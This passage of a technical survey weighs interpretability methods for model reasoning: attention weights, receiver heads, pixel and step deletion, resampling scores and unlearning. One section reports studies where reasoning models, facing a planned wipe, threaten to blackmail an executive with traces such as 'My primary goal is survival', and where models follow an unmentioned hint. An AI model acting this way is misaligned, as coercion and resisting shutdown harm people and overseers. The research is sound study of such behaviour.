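The LSTM's weights helped the simple model more than weights it learned for itself, on all four datasets.

The adversary in the last column comes from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. It minimised

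L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ stands for predictions and α for attention weights, a marks the adversary and b the original model. TVD measures the gap between the two sets of predictions, and λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. Unlike the earlier search, this has to work for all texts with a single set of model weights.

It did work, though less dramatically. On film reviews, an adversary with an F1 of 0.906 had attention weights that differed from the original model's by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. A model trained only to match the original's predictions differed by 0.043. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, but much less easy than the text-by-text search had suggested.

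The simple model usually predicted poorly when given the adversary's weights. On both sets of film reviews it did worse with them than with equal weights, although the adversary predicted as well as the original LSTM. The comparison is less fair on diabetes, where the adversary had already lost accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training gives attention weights something meaningful that an adversary can't easily fake. That seems right, but it is evidence about which words are useful for the task. The adversary also predicted well with its attention on words that are nearly useless out of context, so its hidden states must have carried the information. The original model's hidden states could have done the same.

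The adversarial result may not extend far beyond classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that an attempt to train such adversaries for question answering and inference failed to produce different attention.

By the end of this exchange, the two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accepted that attention correlates weakly with other importance measures in LSTM classifiers, and that very different attention can sometimes accompany the same predictions. Their remaining dispute was partly about the word "explanation". A prediction can have several explanations if they only need to be plausible, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say that people should judge those. They agree that the existence of adversaries should concern researchers who want explanations to be faithful.

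### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues begin their work on attention in reasoning traces by acknowledging that attention weights need not imply a causal link. They hypothesize that later sentences attend more to important sentences, and that particular attention heads are responsible.

Their 20 traces came from DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers of 40 heads each. They chose MATH problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time and used one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged about 4,200 tokens. They left out the sentences at the end of each trace where the answer changed in at most 2% of rollouts.

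For each head, they averaged the attention weights between the tokens of one sentence and the tokens of another, which gives one number per pair of sentences. A sentence's score for that head is the average attention it receives from all later sentences, excluding those closest to it.

To find heads that concentrate on a few sentences, they computed the kurtosis of each head's scores. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, so extreme values dominate it. If one sentence in 100 received all the attention, the kurtosis would be about 98. If half the sentences shared the attention equally and the rest received none, it would be 1. Heads with high kurtosis are the receiver heads. Kurtosis measures how sharp the peaks are, regardless of where they fall, so it doesn't show whether the sentences at the peaks are important.

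Receiver heads are a fairly stable feature of the model. Heads with high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have it on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Much of the agreement between receiver heads therefore seems to come from something that affects attention heads in general, such as a sentence's position.

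Plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks had the highest receiver scores, and calculations had the lowest. Plans and expressions of doubt also rank high under resampling, but self-checks rank fairly low. Later sentences can therefore attend strongly to a check that had little effect on the outcome.

Bogdan and colleagues also passed the traces through the base model, which has had no reasoning training. This is one of the substitutes for the random-weights test. The top sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from receiver heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed no such difference, and they call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". They also ranked sentences separately for each model, so the comparison measures how concentrated the attention is, but not whether the same sentences receive the most attention in both models.

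### Position in the trace

Bogdan and colleagues admit that a sentence's position affects its receiver score in two opposite ways. Early sentences share each token's fixed total of attention with fewer other sentences, which favours them even in an untrained model. But tokens attend more to nearby text, which raises the scores of late sentences because all the text after them is nearby.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measured how attention falls with distance in small language models on ordinary prose. Average attention was 82% to 92% lower at 80 tokens than at 5, and most of the fall came within the first 40 to 50 tokens. Sentences in the reasoning traces average about 29 tokens, so ignoring the nearest four sentences skips more than 100 tokens on average. If larger models behave similarly, this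 removes the steepest part of the distance effect. It does not address the first problem, the growing number of competitors.

Bogdan and colleagues report no sign in exploratory analyses that position undermines their findings, and they made no further correction. It would be easy to check this more directly by measuring how much of each reported correlation remains after controlling for position.

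### Removing the heads

If receiver heads matter for reasoning, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing other heads. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. Receiver heads are more common in late layers, so for each one they removed, they removed a different head from the same layer in the control condition. With no heads removed, accuracy was 64.1%.

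Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Removing 256 receiver heads left accuracy at 48.8%, compared with 52.7% after removing 256 control heads, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. With 512 heads removed, more than a quarter of all heads in the model, accuracy was 27.7% for receiver heads and 37.3% for controls, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.02). Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than others, but the effect is clear only when a very large number of heads are removed.

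This is evidence about the heads, and concluding anything about the sentences they attend to takes a further step. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how that step can fail. In a 7-billion-parameter model doing time arithmetic, removing five selected heads damaged the answers, and restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Yet the head carried general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. Copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt favoured the addition prompt's answer no more than a control that kept the same operation. The tasks were short and single-step, but the same caution applies to receiver heads, which could be necessary for reasons unrelated to the sentences they attend to most.

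### Blocking attention to a sentence

To measure causes more directly, Bogdan and colleagues keep the trace as written but prevent every later token from attending to one chosen sentence, in all heads and layers. They measure the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for each later token with and without the block, then average the logarithms of these divergences over each later sentence. This gives each pair of sentences a score for how much the later one depended on access to the earlier one.

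In the trace about boxes of pens, blocking "3 × 8 = 24" should make the "24" in "24 − 5 = 19" harder for the model to predict. It should have little effect on "The answer is 19", because the model can still copy the 19 from the steps in between. Blocking is therefore meant to measure a sentence's direct effects, while resampling is meant to measure its total effects.

Bogdan and colleagues illustrate this with the problem about the binary digits of a hexadecimal number. Blocking shows a link from the first sentence that casts doubt on the answer 20 to the one that reaches 19, and from there to the question of why the two answers differ. It also shows a link from the first doubt to the explanation that leading zeros don't count. This is a plausible account of how the model corrected itself, but one trace can't establish that the method is faithful.

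Training also never included sentences hidden in this way. Later text may refer to a sentence that the model can no longer access, and some of the measured change may be a reaction to that. Bogdan and colleagues accept that the method relies on unnatural inputs, so they check it against resampling, which doesn't.

### How much agreement is 0.2?

The checks give these rank correlations (Spearman's ρ), averaged over the 20 traces:

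| Comparison | Average ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver scores and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver scores and attention blocking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Attention blocking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Attention blocking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Receiver scores correlated positively with resampling in 18 of the 20 traces, and blocking correlated positively with resampling over all pairs in 19, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance. Bogdan and colleagues call the blocking correlations "substantial" given that the methods measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy.

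Spearman's ρ is usually higher than Kendall's τ on the same data, and a ρ of 0.22 corresponds to a τ of about 0.15, or agreement on roughly 57% of pairs. Jain and Wallace called larger correlations weak. Most of the 2019 correlations between attention and leave-one-out were at least twice that τ. The comparison isn't quite fair, because leave-one-out gives the same result every time, whereas resampling estimates effects on later sentences from 100 random rollouts.

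Noise can explain only part of the gap. An observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is a measure's correlation with a repeat of itself. If attention blocking is perfectly repeatable and resampling has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.28 would appear as 0.20. For a true correlation of 0.7 to appear as 0.20, the reliability of resampling would have to be about 0.08, which would make it too noisy to be a useful check. Splitting the rollouts into two halves and comparing the results would show how reliable resampling actually is.

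The argument about different effects is stronger. Direct and total effects should be most alike for neighbouring sentences, because there are fewer intermediate steps, and the correlation does rise to 0.34 there. But distance could also contribute to the agreement. Sentences probably affect their neighbours most on either measure, so a score based only on the distance between two sentences might correlate with both.

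These correlations are good evidence that the methods have something in common, but they are much too low for one method to replace another in identifying which sentences mattered in a particular trace.

### Filtering steps by attention

Two studies from 2026 used attention scores in practice and got better results. Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, examined the attention from a model's written solution to the steps of the reasoning before it. They had three language models label steps as essential or redundant on 300 fairly easy problems, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They then paired essential steps with redundant ones and checked which attention heads gave the essential step more attention per token. The best head did so for 95% of pairs in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Most heads did no better than chance.

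These labels record which steps other models rated as essential, and in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, using a language model's ratings to choose which steps to delete worked worse than deleting them in random order. But Nie and colleagues also ran a causal test on harder competition problems, in which they removed 30% of the steps from each correct trace and had the model write its solution from the rest. Removing the steps with the highest attention scores reduced the share of problems solved, while removing the lowest-scoring steps made little difference.

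This is the best evidence here that attention can identify steps that matter, but it has two gaps. The measure counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds, so removing low-attention steps could make individual attempts less reliable without changing the score. Also, the high-attention steps may just be the ones that state the result. Ruling this out would require comparing them with a random 30% and with the last 30% of the trace.

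Nie and colleagues then used the scores in training to discourage redundant steps. The smaller model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 61.8%, and its answers became 61% shorter. Most of this improvement came from the underlying method, which rewards short correct answers without using attention and reached 62.2% accuracy. Adding attention scores shortened the answers by a further 23%, a useful gain in efficiency, but lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

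Their selected heads also seem to favour different steps from the receiver heads. Nie and colleagues give unnecessary reflection and verification as typical redundant steps, while receiver heads attend strongly to self-checks. The two studies use different models and measure attention from different parts of the text, so their results don't contradict each other. But which steps a model appears to attend to depends on which of hundreds of heads a researcher picks.

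*Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to help detect wrong answers. Irrelevant and repetitive steps in a reasoning trace can obscure the signals that a detector needs, so the method removes steps that receive little attention from the last token of the answer. On one benchmark, this raised a detector's score from 68.6 to 80.5, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Keeping a random selection of steps instead lowered the score to 63.2.

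Attention therefore beat random selection easily. But two of the four existing step-selection methods in the comparison scored higher (83.2 and 82.3), and a filter that Fang and colleagues trained on attention scores from many traces reached 87.3. They suggest that attention is informative on average but varies too much with each trace's length and structure to be a reliable filter on its own. Their attention score also sums attention over all of a step's tokens, which favours long steps. In any case, a step can help a detector recognise a wrong answer without having influenced that answer.

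Dangal and Shakya increased small models' attention to prepositions, articles and punctuation by 16% to 24%, because other experiments had suggested that these tokens help models keep track of context. Two models showed no significant improvement, one improved at short distances but got slightly worse at longer ones, and a fourth seemed to get worse, though on very few runs. Inserting new commas at clause boundaries did help. They conclude that what the model computes at these tokens' positions matters more than how much attention the tokens receive.

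They verified the increase only at a distance of 5 tokens, so the results at longer distances are less certain. They also argue that a model's loss of attention with distance doesn't predict how well it retrieves facts, but their main comparison is consistent with it doing so. OPT-1.3B lost less attention with distance than LLaMA-1B, and at 80 tokens it ranked the right name above three distractors 84% of the time, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-1B.

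### Verdict

The same failure appears in reasoning models, where attention scores for reasoning steps are only weakly related to what happens when researchers block or resample those steps. The likely cause is the mixing of information between positions, which is greater in a reasoning model than in an LSTM. None of these studies tests the other half of the 2019 criticism, that very different attention can lead to the same output. Attention scores from carefully selected heads work better, at least for deciding which steps a model can do without.

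The equal-weights test applies best to reasoning models. A researcher could make a receiver head spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens instead of removing it. If accuracy holds up under even attention but drops when the head is removed, the head matters but the particular sentences it attends to don't. Step filtering adapts the test of whether another model can use the attention weights, but it measures whether the weights are useful rather than whether the original model relies on them. Researchers could in principle also train several copies of a large reasoning model from different random starts, or train an adversary, but either would take a lot of compute.

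Studies of receiver heads also need to compare them with randomly chosen heads, a control that the 2019 debate lacked. Bogdan and colleagues make this comparison, and much of the apparent agreement between receiver heads also appears between random heads. For now, attention is most useful for choosing which sentences to resample, since it takes almost no compute and resampling takes a lot.

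## Deleting pixels and deleting steps: scores taken on unnatural inputs

Blocking attention to a sentence puts a model in a situation it never saw in training, and deleting part of any input can do the same. Suppose someone paints over half the pixels in a photograph of a dog and the classifier stops labeling it "dog". The hidden pixels may have held the evidence, or the classifier may just be bad at half-painted photographs, and we can't tell which from the output alone. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from.

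### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy can drop because damaged images look unfamiliar to a classifier. Their ResNet-50 classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the information a classifier needs, and about five-sixths of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures.

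They built a benchmark on this idea and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It tests an attribution method in four steps:

1. Use the method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

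Removing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should make accuracy fall a lot, because those pixels matter. Two controls, a random order and an edge detector, rank pixels without using the model. The full experiment covered three collections of photographs and used 540 altered datasets. This table gives the ImageNet results with 90% of pixels removed.

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
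|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.41 |

Three popular methods did worse than random order. Hooker and colleagues write that this held for every dataset and every share of pixels removed, but their figures contain small exceptions. For example, removing 10% of the pixels from photographs of birds lowered accuracy to 58.5% when the pixels were selected by guided backpropagation and to 60.1% when they were selected at random.

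The two successful methods make 15 copies of the image, each with different random noise, and compute a gradient map for each copy. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the 15 scores for each pixel, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why these methods work so well, but they noticed that both tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered across the picture.

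The ROAR test deletes the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest, retrains the network, and measures how much accuracy falls. A retrained network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, so a method that removes one compact area has an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a small experiment that supports this. In a ROAR test on small images, two methods with smooth maps slightly outperformed the one the paper proposes. When the proposed method's maps were smoothed too, it did about as well as the other two. A method's ROAR ranking therefore depends partly on how clumped its maps are.

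The results also depend on how the sign of the scores is treated. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so a pixel with a steep negative slope counted as unimportant. When they squared the scores first, which ranks pixels by the magnitude of their scores, all three popular methods did slightly better than random. Simonyan and colleagues had used absolute values, so the worst result for gradients does not apply to the original saliency map.

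### A different model gives the verdict

ROAR's main weakness is that it tests retrained networks rather than the one that produced the scores. Hooker and colleagues accept this but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

Their test on artificial data shows that removing useless features can lower accuracy if the model isn't retrained. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried any signal, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone.

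This fairly demonstrates that retraining shows where the information is. But all 16 features shared the same background noise, and a least-squares model can use the useless features to subtract that noise from the useful ones. It gives them weight for this reason, so removing them hurts that model, while the retrained model learns to manage without them. ROAR identifies the features a model of this type needs, which can differ from the features this model uses.

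*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out a related limit: ROAR addresses which variables matter to a model's overall accuracy, not which ones matter to any specific prediction.

If researchers skip the retraining, the result depends on what they replace the deleted pixels with. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the ranking changed with the replacement. They also proved that this happens in linear models, where gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the best possible methods if the replacement is zero, and the plain gradient is among the best if the replacement is the original value plus random noise.

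The investor from the first example shows why. Setting the first investment to zero costs $10,500 and setting the second to zero costs $5,000, so the first looks more important. But adding random amounts to the second changes the outcome almost ten times as much as adding similar amounts to the first.

Picard and colleagues tested existing replacements and found that none both removed the information and kept the image natural. They then improved this trade-off by using optimisation to generate a replacement picture for each model.

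### Deleted words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examined the same problem in text, but they disagree with Hooker and colleagues about what is wrong. They argue that if removing words from the input changes a single trained model's output, the removal is unambiguously the cause.

They argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what a model learned from its data, but a model's output on a kind of input absent from its training data depends heavily on other things, such as its random starting weights. They give the example of a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. If we "remove" the word by replacing it with a placeholder token, every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the placeholder. The model never learned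 what to do with the placeholder, so its output there is more or less arbitrary.

They compared five ways of removing words, using ten copies each of two language models. Replacing words with the placeholder and hiding words from the attention heads reduced accuracy the least. Setting the words' embeddings to zero reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the placeholder did. These results give mild support to Bogdan and colleagues' blocking method, which also hides text from attention.

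The fifth method was to average the model's predictions over words that another language model rated as likely in the gap. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method, although we might expect it to give the most natural inputs. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how natural an input is, but an unfamiliar input is only one reason a model might give a wrong label.

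A fluent replacement can also change the meaning of the text so that a different label is correct. The same problem arises with natural replacements for reasoning steps.

Their remedy is to train the model on damaged inputs from the start. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps the same label but has most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points.

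The special training also changed the importance scores. In one standard test, the goal is to find a few words that are enough by themselves to keep the model confident. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a search through random sets of words found sets that left the ordinary model 1.5 points *more* confident than the full text did, while the best sets for the specially trained model left it 15.4 points less confident. Other datasets showed no large change on this test. But in a companion test, where the goal is to find words whose removal lowers confidence, the scores from random search got worse on all of them. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs make it easier to find some fragment that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

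Unlike ROAR, this approach can test one explanation of one prediction. But it still needs a model with special training, and no reasoning model already in use has had that training.

### Cutting and corrupting a trace

Lanham and colleagues applied deletion tests to written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). One test cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately. In another, a language model inserts a mistake into one step, and the original model answers from the altered trace. If the answer changes, the model presumably relied on its reasoning.

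In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) ran the mistake test on four language models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. The answer changed in 16% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

These figures are hard to interpret. Suppose we change "3 × 8 = 24" to "3 × 8 = 26" in the trace about boxes of pens. If the model still answers 19, it may have ignored the step, corrected the mistake, or known the answer already. If it answers 21, it followed the text. If it answers something else, the strange text may have confused it.

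Cutting a trace short creates a less unnatural input, since the model wrote everything before the cut. But forcing an immediate answer still adds an interruption the model would not have produced, and the test can only detect what the model has worked out by that point.

### Five scores for the same step

Resampling avoids both problems by having the model generate its own continuation. Researchers have defined several resampling scores, which differ in which rollouts they compare.

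| Score | Answers with the step | Answers without the step | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-answer importance | Forced right after the step | Forced right before the step | Steps that work through later reasoning |
| Resampling importance | Rollouts from after the step | All rollouts from before the step | Steps the model would have written anyway |
| Counterfactual importance | Rollouts from after the step | Rollouts that start with a sentence of different meaning | Content that comes back later |
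| Counterfactual++ importance | Rollouts from after the step | Rollouts in which the content never appears | Content that almost always comes back |
| Advantage | Rollouts from after the step | All rollouts from before the step | Necessary steps the model would have written anyway |

The first four scores measure the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. For counterfactual importance, the formula is

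importance(Sᵢ) = KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ is the sentence the model writes in its place, A and A′ are the final answers with and without Sᵢ, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". To judge this, an embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their lists is below 0.8.

Du and colleagues calculate a step's advantage as Q − V, where V is the probability of a chosen outcome before the step and Q is its probability afterwards. The outcome can be the correct answer or whichever answer the original trace gave. Using the trace's answer is better for finding out what drove the model's behaviour. They prefer advantage to KL divergence because its sign shows whether a step helped or hurt. KL divergence can also be large just because probability moved from one irrelevant answer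 to another.

The weaker model in the pens example shows how far apart the scores can be. It reaches 19 in 60 of 100 rollouts from the question alone, and in 95 of 100 once it has written the plan. Suppose that the 100 rollouts from the question divide like this:

- In 40, the model immediately writes an equivalent plan, and 38 of them reach 19.
- In 20, it starts differently but comes to the plan later, and 19 reach 19.
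- In 40, it never writes the plan, and 3 reach 19.

The plan's advantage is 35 percentage points, as before. Counterfactual importance leaves out the 40 rollouts with an immediate plan, so it compares 95% with 22 out of 60, or 37%. Counterfactual++ importance compares 95% with 3 out of 40, or 7.5%. The resampling, counterfactual and counterfactual++ scores are 0.56, 1.26 and 2.51 as KL divergences.

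All of these are correct answers to different questions, but the last one needs particular care because it selects rollouts by what happened *after* the step. A rollout in which the model never reaches the plan may have gone wrong for some other reason, or stopped early and had fewer chances to mention the plan. Some of the 2.51 could therefore come from the selection and not from the missing plan.

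Bogdan and colleagues also use resampling to measure one sentence's effect on a later one. They compare how often a sentence like the later one appears in rollouts with and without the earlier one. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, the model gets a difference of 89 and then writes that this seems large. The probability of a sentence that starts a recheck was 0.32 higher with that remark than without it.

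### How many bits are in 66666?

The hexadecimal problem shows what a forced answer misses. The correct answer is that 66666 needs 19 binary digits, or bits. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits, which would make 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count.

The model starts with the tempting method of counting the five digits and multiplying by four, which gives 20. The share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 12, the model expresses doubt and mentions that a leading zero might affect the count. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal and working out how many bits that would need. Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

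The model takes another 28 sentences to reach the answer. It finds that the number is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), and arrives at 19 bits in sentence 41. Forced answers right after sentence 13 are never correct, so a forced-answer score would probably credit the arithmetic near sentence 41 instead, though the model was already likely to succeed by then.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 in other rollouts. Two led to the right answer. The first proposed converting to decimal first, and the second proposed converting the number step by step. The other three led to a wrong answer, and two of them started converting individual digits to binary. The first successful replacement is the same plan as sentence 13. Counting it as a rollout "without" the plan would make the plan look less important than it was, which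 is why the similarity filter matters.

In the rollouts, the doubt about the leading zero did not improve the model's chances until the model had also settled on a different method. A person reading this trace might well have chosen sentence 12, because it mentions the zero.

### Sentences the model could have written

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether it matters who writes a replacement step. In one scenario, a model acts as an AI assistant at a company and reads emails revealing that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. A second scenario involves whistleblowing.

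Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were off-policy, meaning they were written by hand or taken from another model or from a different trace by the same model. For the on-policy version, they sampled many continuations at the chosen point and picked one with the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences had little effect on how often the models made threats, while the on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the threats. Macar and colleagues also recorded how the text continued immediately after each insertion. The table gives the percentage of insertions that the model ignored and the percentage that changed its plan. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but carried on as before.

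| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other trace | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

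In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as other sentences, but on-policy sentences changed the models' plans only slightly more often. On maths problems, the models ignored on-policy sentences more often than any other kind, and handwritten sentences changed the most plans. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of using on-policy sentences may depend on the domain, and suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

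The table also lacks a row for traces with no insertion. Models often change direction within a sentence or two anyway, so we don't know how many of these changes the insertions caused. More than 60% of the off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario came before a change of plan, yet they barely affected the outcome.

The larger effects on outcomes are more convincing, but on-policy sentences may work better because they are more specific, and not only because they are more natural. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One of the resampled sentences, "However, that's speculative", criticised the particular idea the model had just proposed. Macar and colleagues also tried sentences from an AI agent that could see the probability the model assigned to each word. These were still less effective than resampled ones, which suggests that high probability alone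 isn't enough. Comparing resampled sentences with handwritten ones that criticise the same idea would help to separate the effect of specificity from that of naturalness.

### Do statements about survival drive blackmail?

The traces in the blackmail scenario often include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." To find out whether these sentences matter, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

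A model can easily write such a sentence again after someone removes it, so they also measured resilience. They resampled from the sentence onwards and looked for the closest match in the new text. If the match was close enough, they resampled from there and repeated the process. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it takes until no close match appears.

Statements about survival had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was also tiny, at 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points between two outcomes that started equally likely. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher. Ordinary counterfactual importance had been fairly similar across all the categories, so the stricter score changed the result.

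Macar and colleagues suggest that statements about survival are more rationalisations than causes. That is a reasonable claim about the sentences, but the finding is weaker evidence about the motive, because the emails about the wipe are still in the prompt and a model could act to prevent the wipe without writing that it wants to survive. They call this a null finding and do not treat it as definitive evidence about self-preservation.

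### Where resampling runs short

The most obvious limit of Bogdan and colleagues' method is the amount of computation it needs. If each rollout is about as long as the rest of the original trace, explaining an average trace of 4,200 tokens takes roughly 30 million tokens.

In a study of how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues used a design that needs less compute. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, ran a single rollout from each sentence, and averaged the effects over sentences with similar meanings. Sentences saying that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the share of "yes" decisions by about 1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the résumé. This design works well for estimating the usual effect of a kind of sentence, but it can't show what effect a sentence had in one particular trace.

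The similarity filter is another weak point. Bogdan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 because that was the median similarity between original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different regardless of their content. Embedding models also tend to capture a sentence's topic better than its exact content, so one might rate "24 − 5 = 19" and "24 − 5 = 18" as nearly identical. The filter would then discard the wrong calculation, which is the replacement that would show that the right one mattered.

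When a model is nearly certain what to write next, the filter also leaves very little data. If 95 of 100 rollouts begin with an equivalent sentence, the score depends on the other five. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten remaining rollouts. They also found that resampling a calculation yields a different sentence less often than resampling a plan or an expression of doubt. So the finding that plans matter more than calculations is based on less data for calculations, and the filter may also push their scores down. Repeating the analysis with several thresholds and embedding models would show how much the finding depends on those choices.

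Advantage needs no filter, but it is close to zero when the answer is already nearly certain. This will happen more often as models improve. When Du and colleagues turned on a small model's "thinking" mode, the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step rose from 24% to 61%.

Finally, scoring steps one at a time can miss an influence that builds gradually. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it. They chose 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the question, pasted in the first part of the trace and let the model continue. The more of the trace they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Each sentence could therefore score close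 to zero even though the sentences together changed the answer.

### Erasing a step from the weights

All of these methods change the text but not the model. Tutek and colleagues object that deleting a step from the text doesn't delete the knowledge behind it, since the model can reconstruct the step from its weights. They therefore try to remove that knowledge from the weights, using a technique called unlearning.

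One method fine-tunes a copy of the model for each sentence in a trace, making the sentence's content words less probable while penalising changes to the copy's predictions on steps from four other questions. The altered copy then answers the original question without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, the method counts the model's internal reasoning as having relied on what the sentence said.

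The side effects appeared small. The altered models gave the same answers as before to about 95% to 99% of other questions from the same dataset, and their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Unlearning changed between 22% and 86% of the answers. In 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, it changed more answers than the inserted mistakes did.

But these checks only test whether unlearning damages answers to other questions, not whether unlearning something irrelevant would change the answer to the same question. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) added that control by making the model unlearn either an unrelated sentence of similar length or the original sentence with its words in random order. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed for a model with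 8 billion parameters.

| Questions | Real step | Unrelated step | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 40.6 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.1 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Sports | 26.9 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| StrategyQA | 34.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| Average | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

On average, unlearning an unrelated step changed answers about 60% as often as unlearning the real one. On one question, about which object refracts light, the model changed its answer after unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

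The way the test counts changes probably contributes to this. It applies up to five rounds of unlearning to every step, and a single changed answer at any point is enough to count. A trace with six steps therefore gives an unstable answer up to 30 chances to flip. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that longer traces had more changed answers, with both the controls and the real steps.

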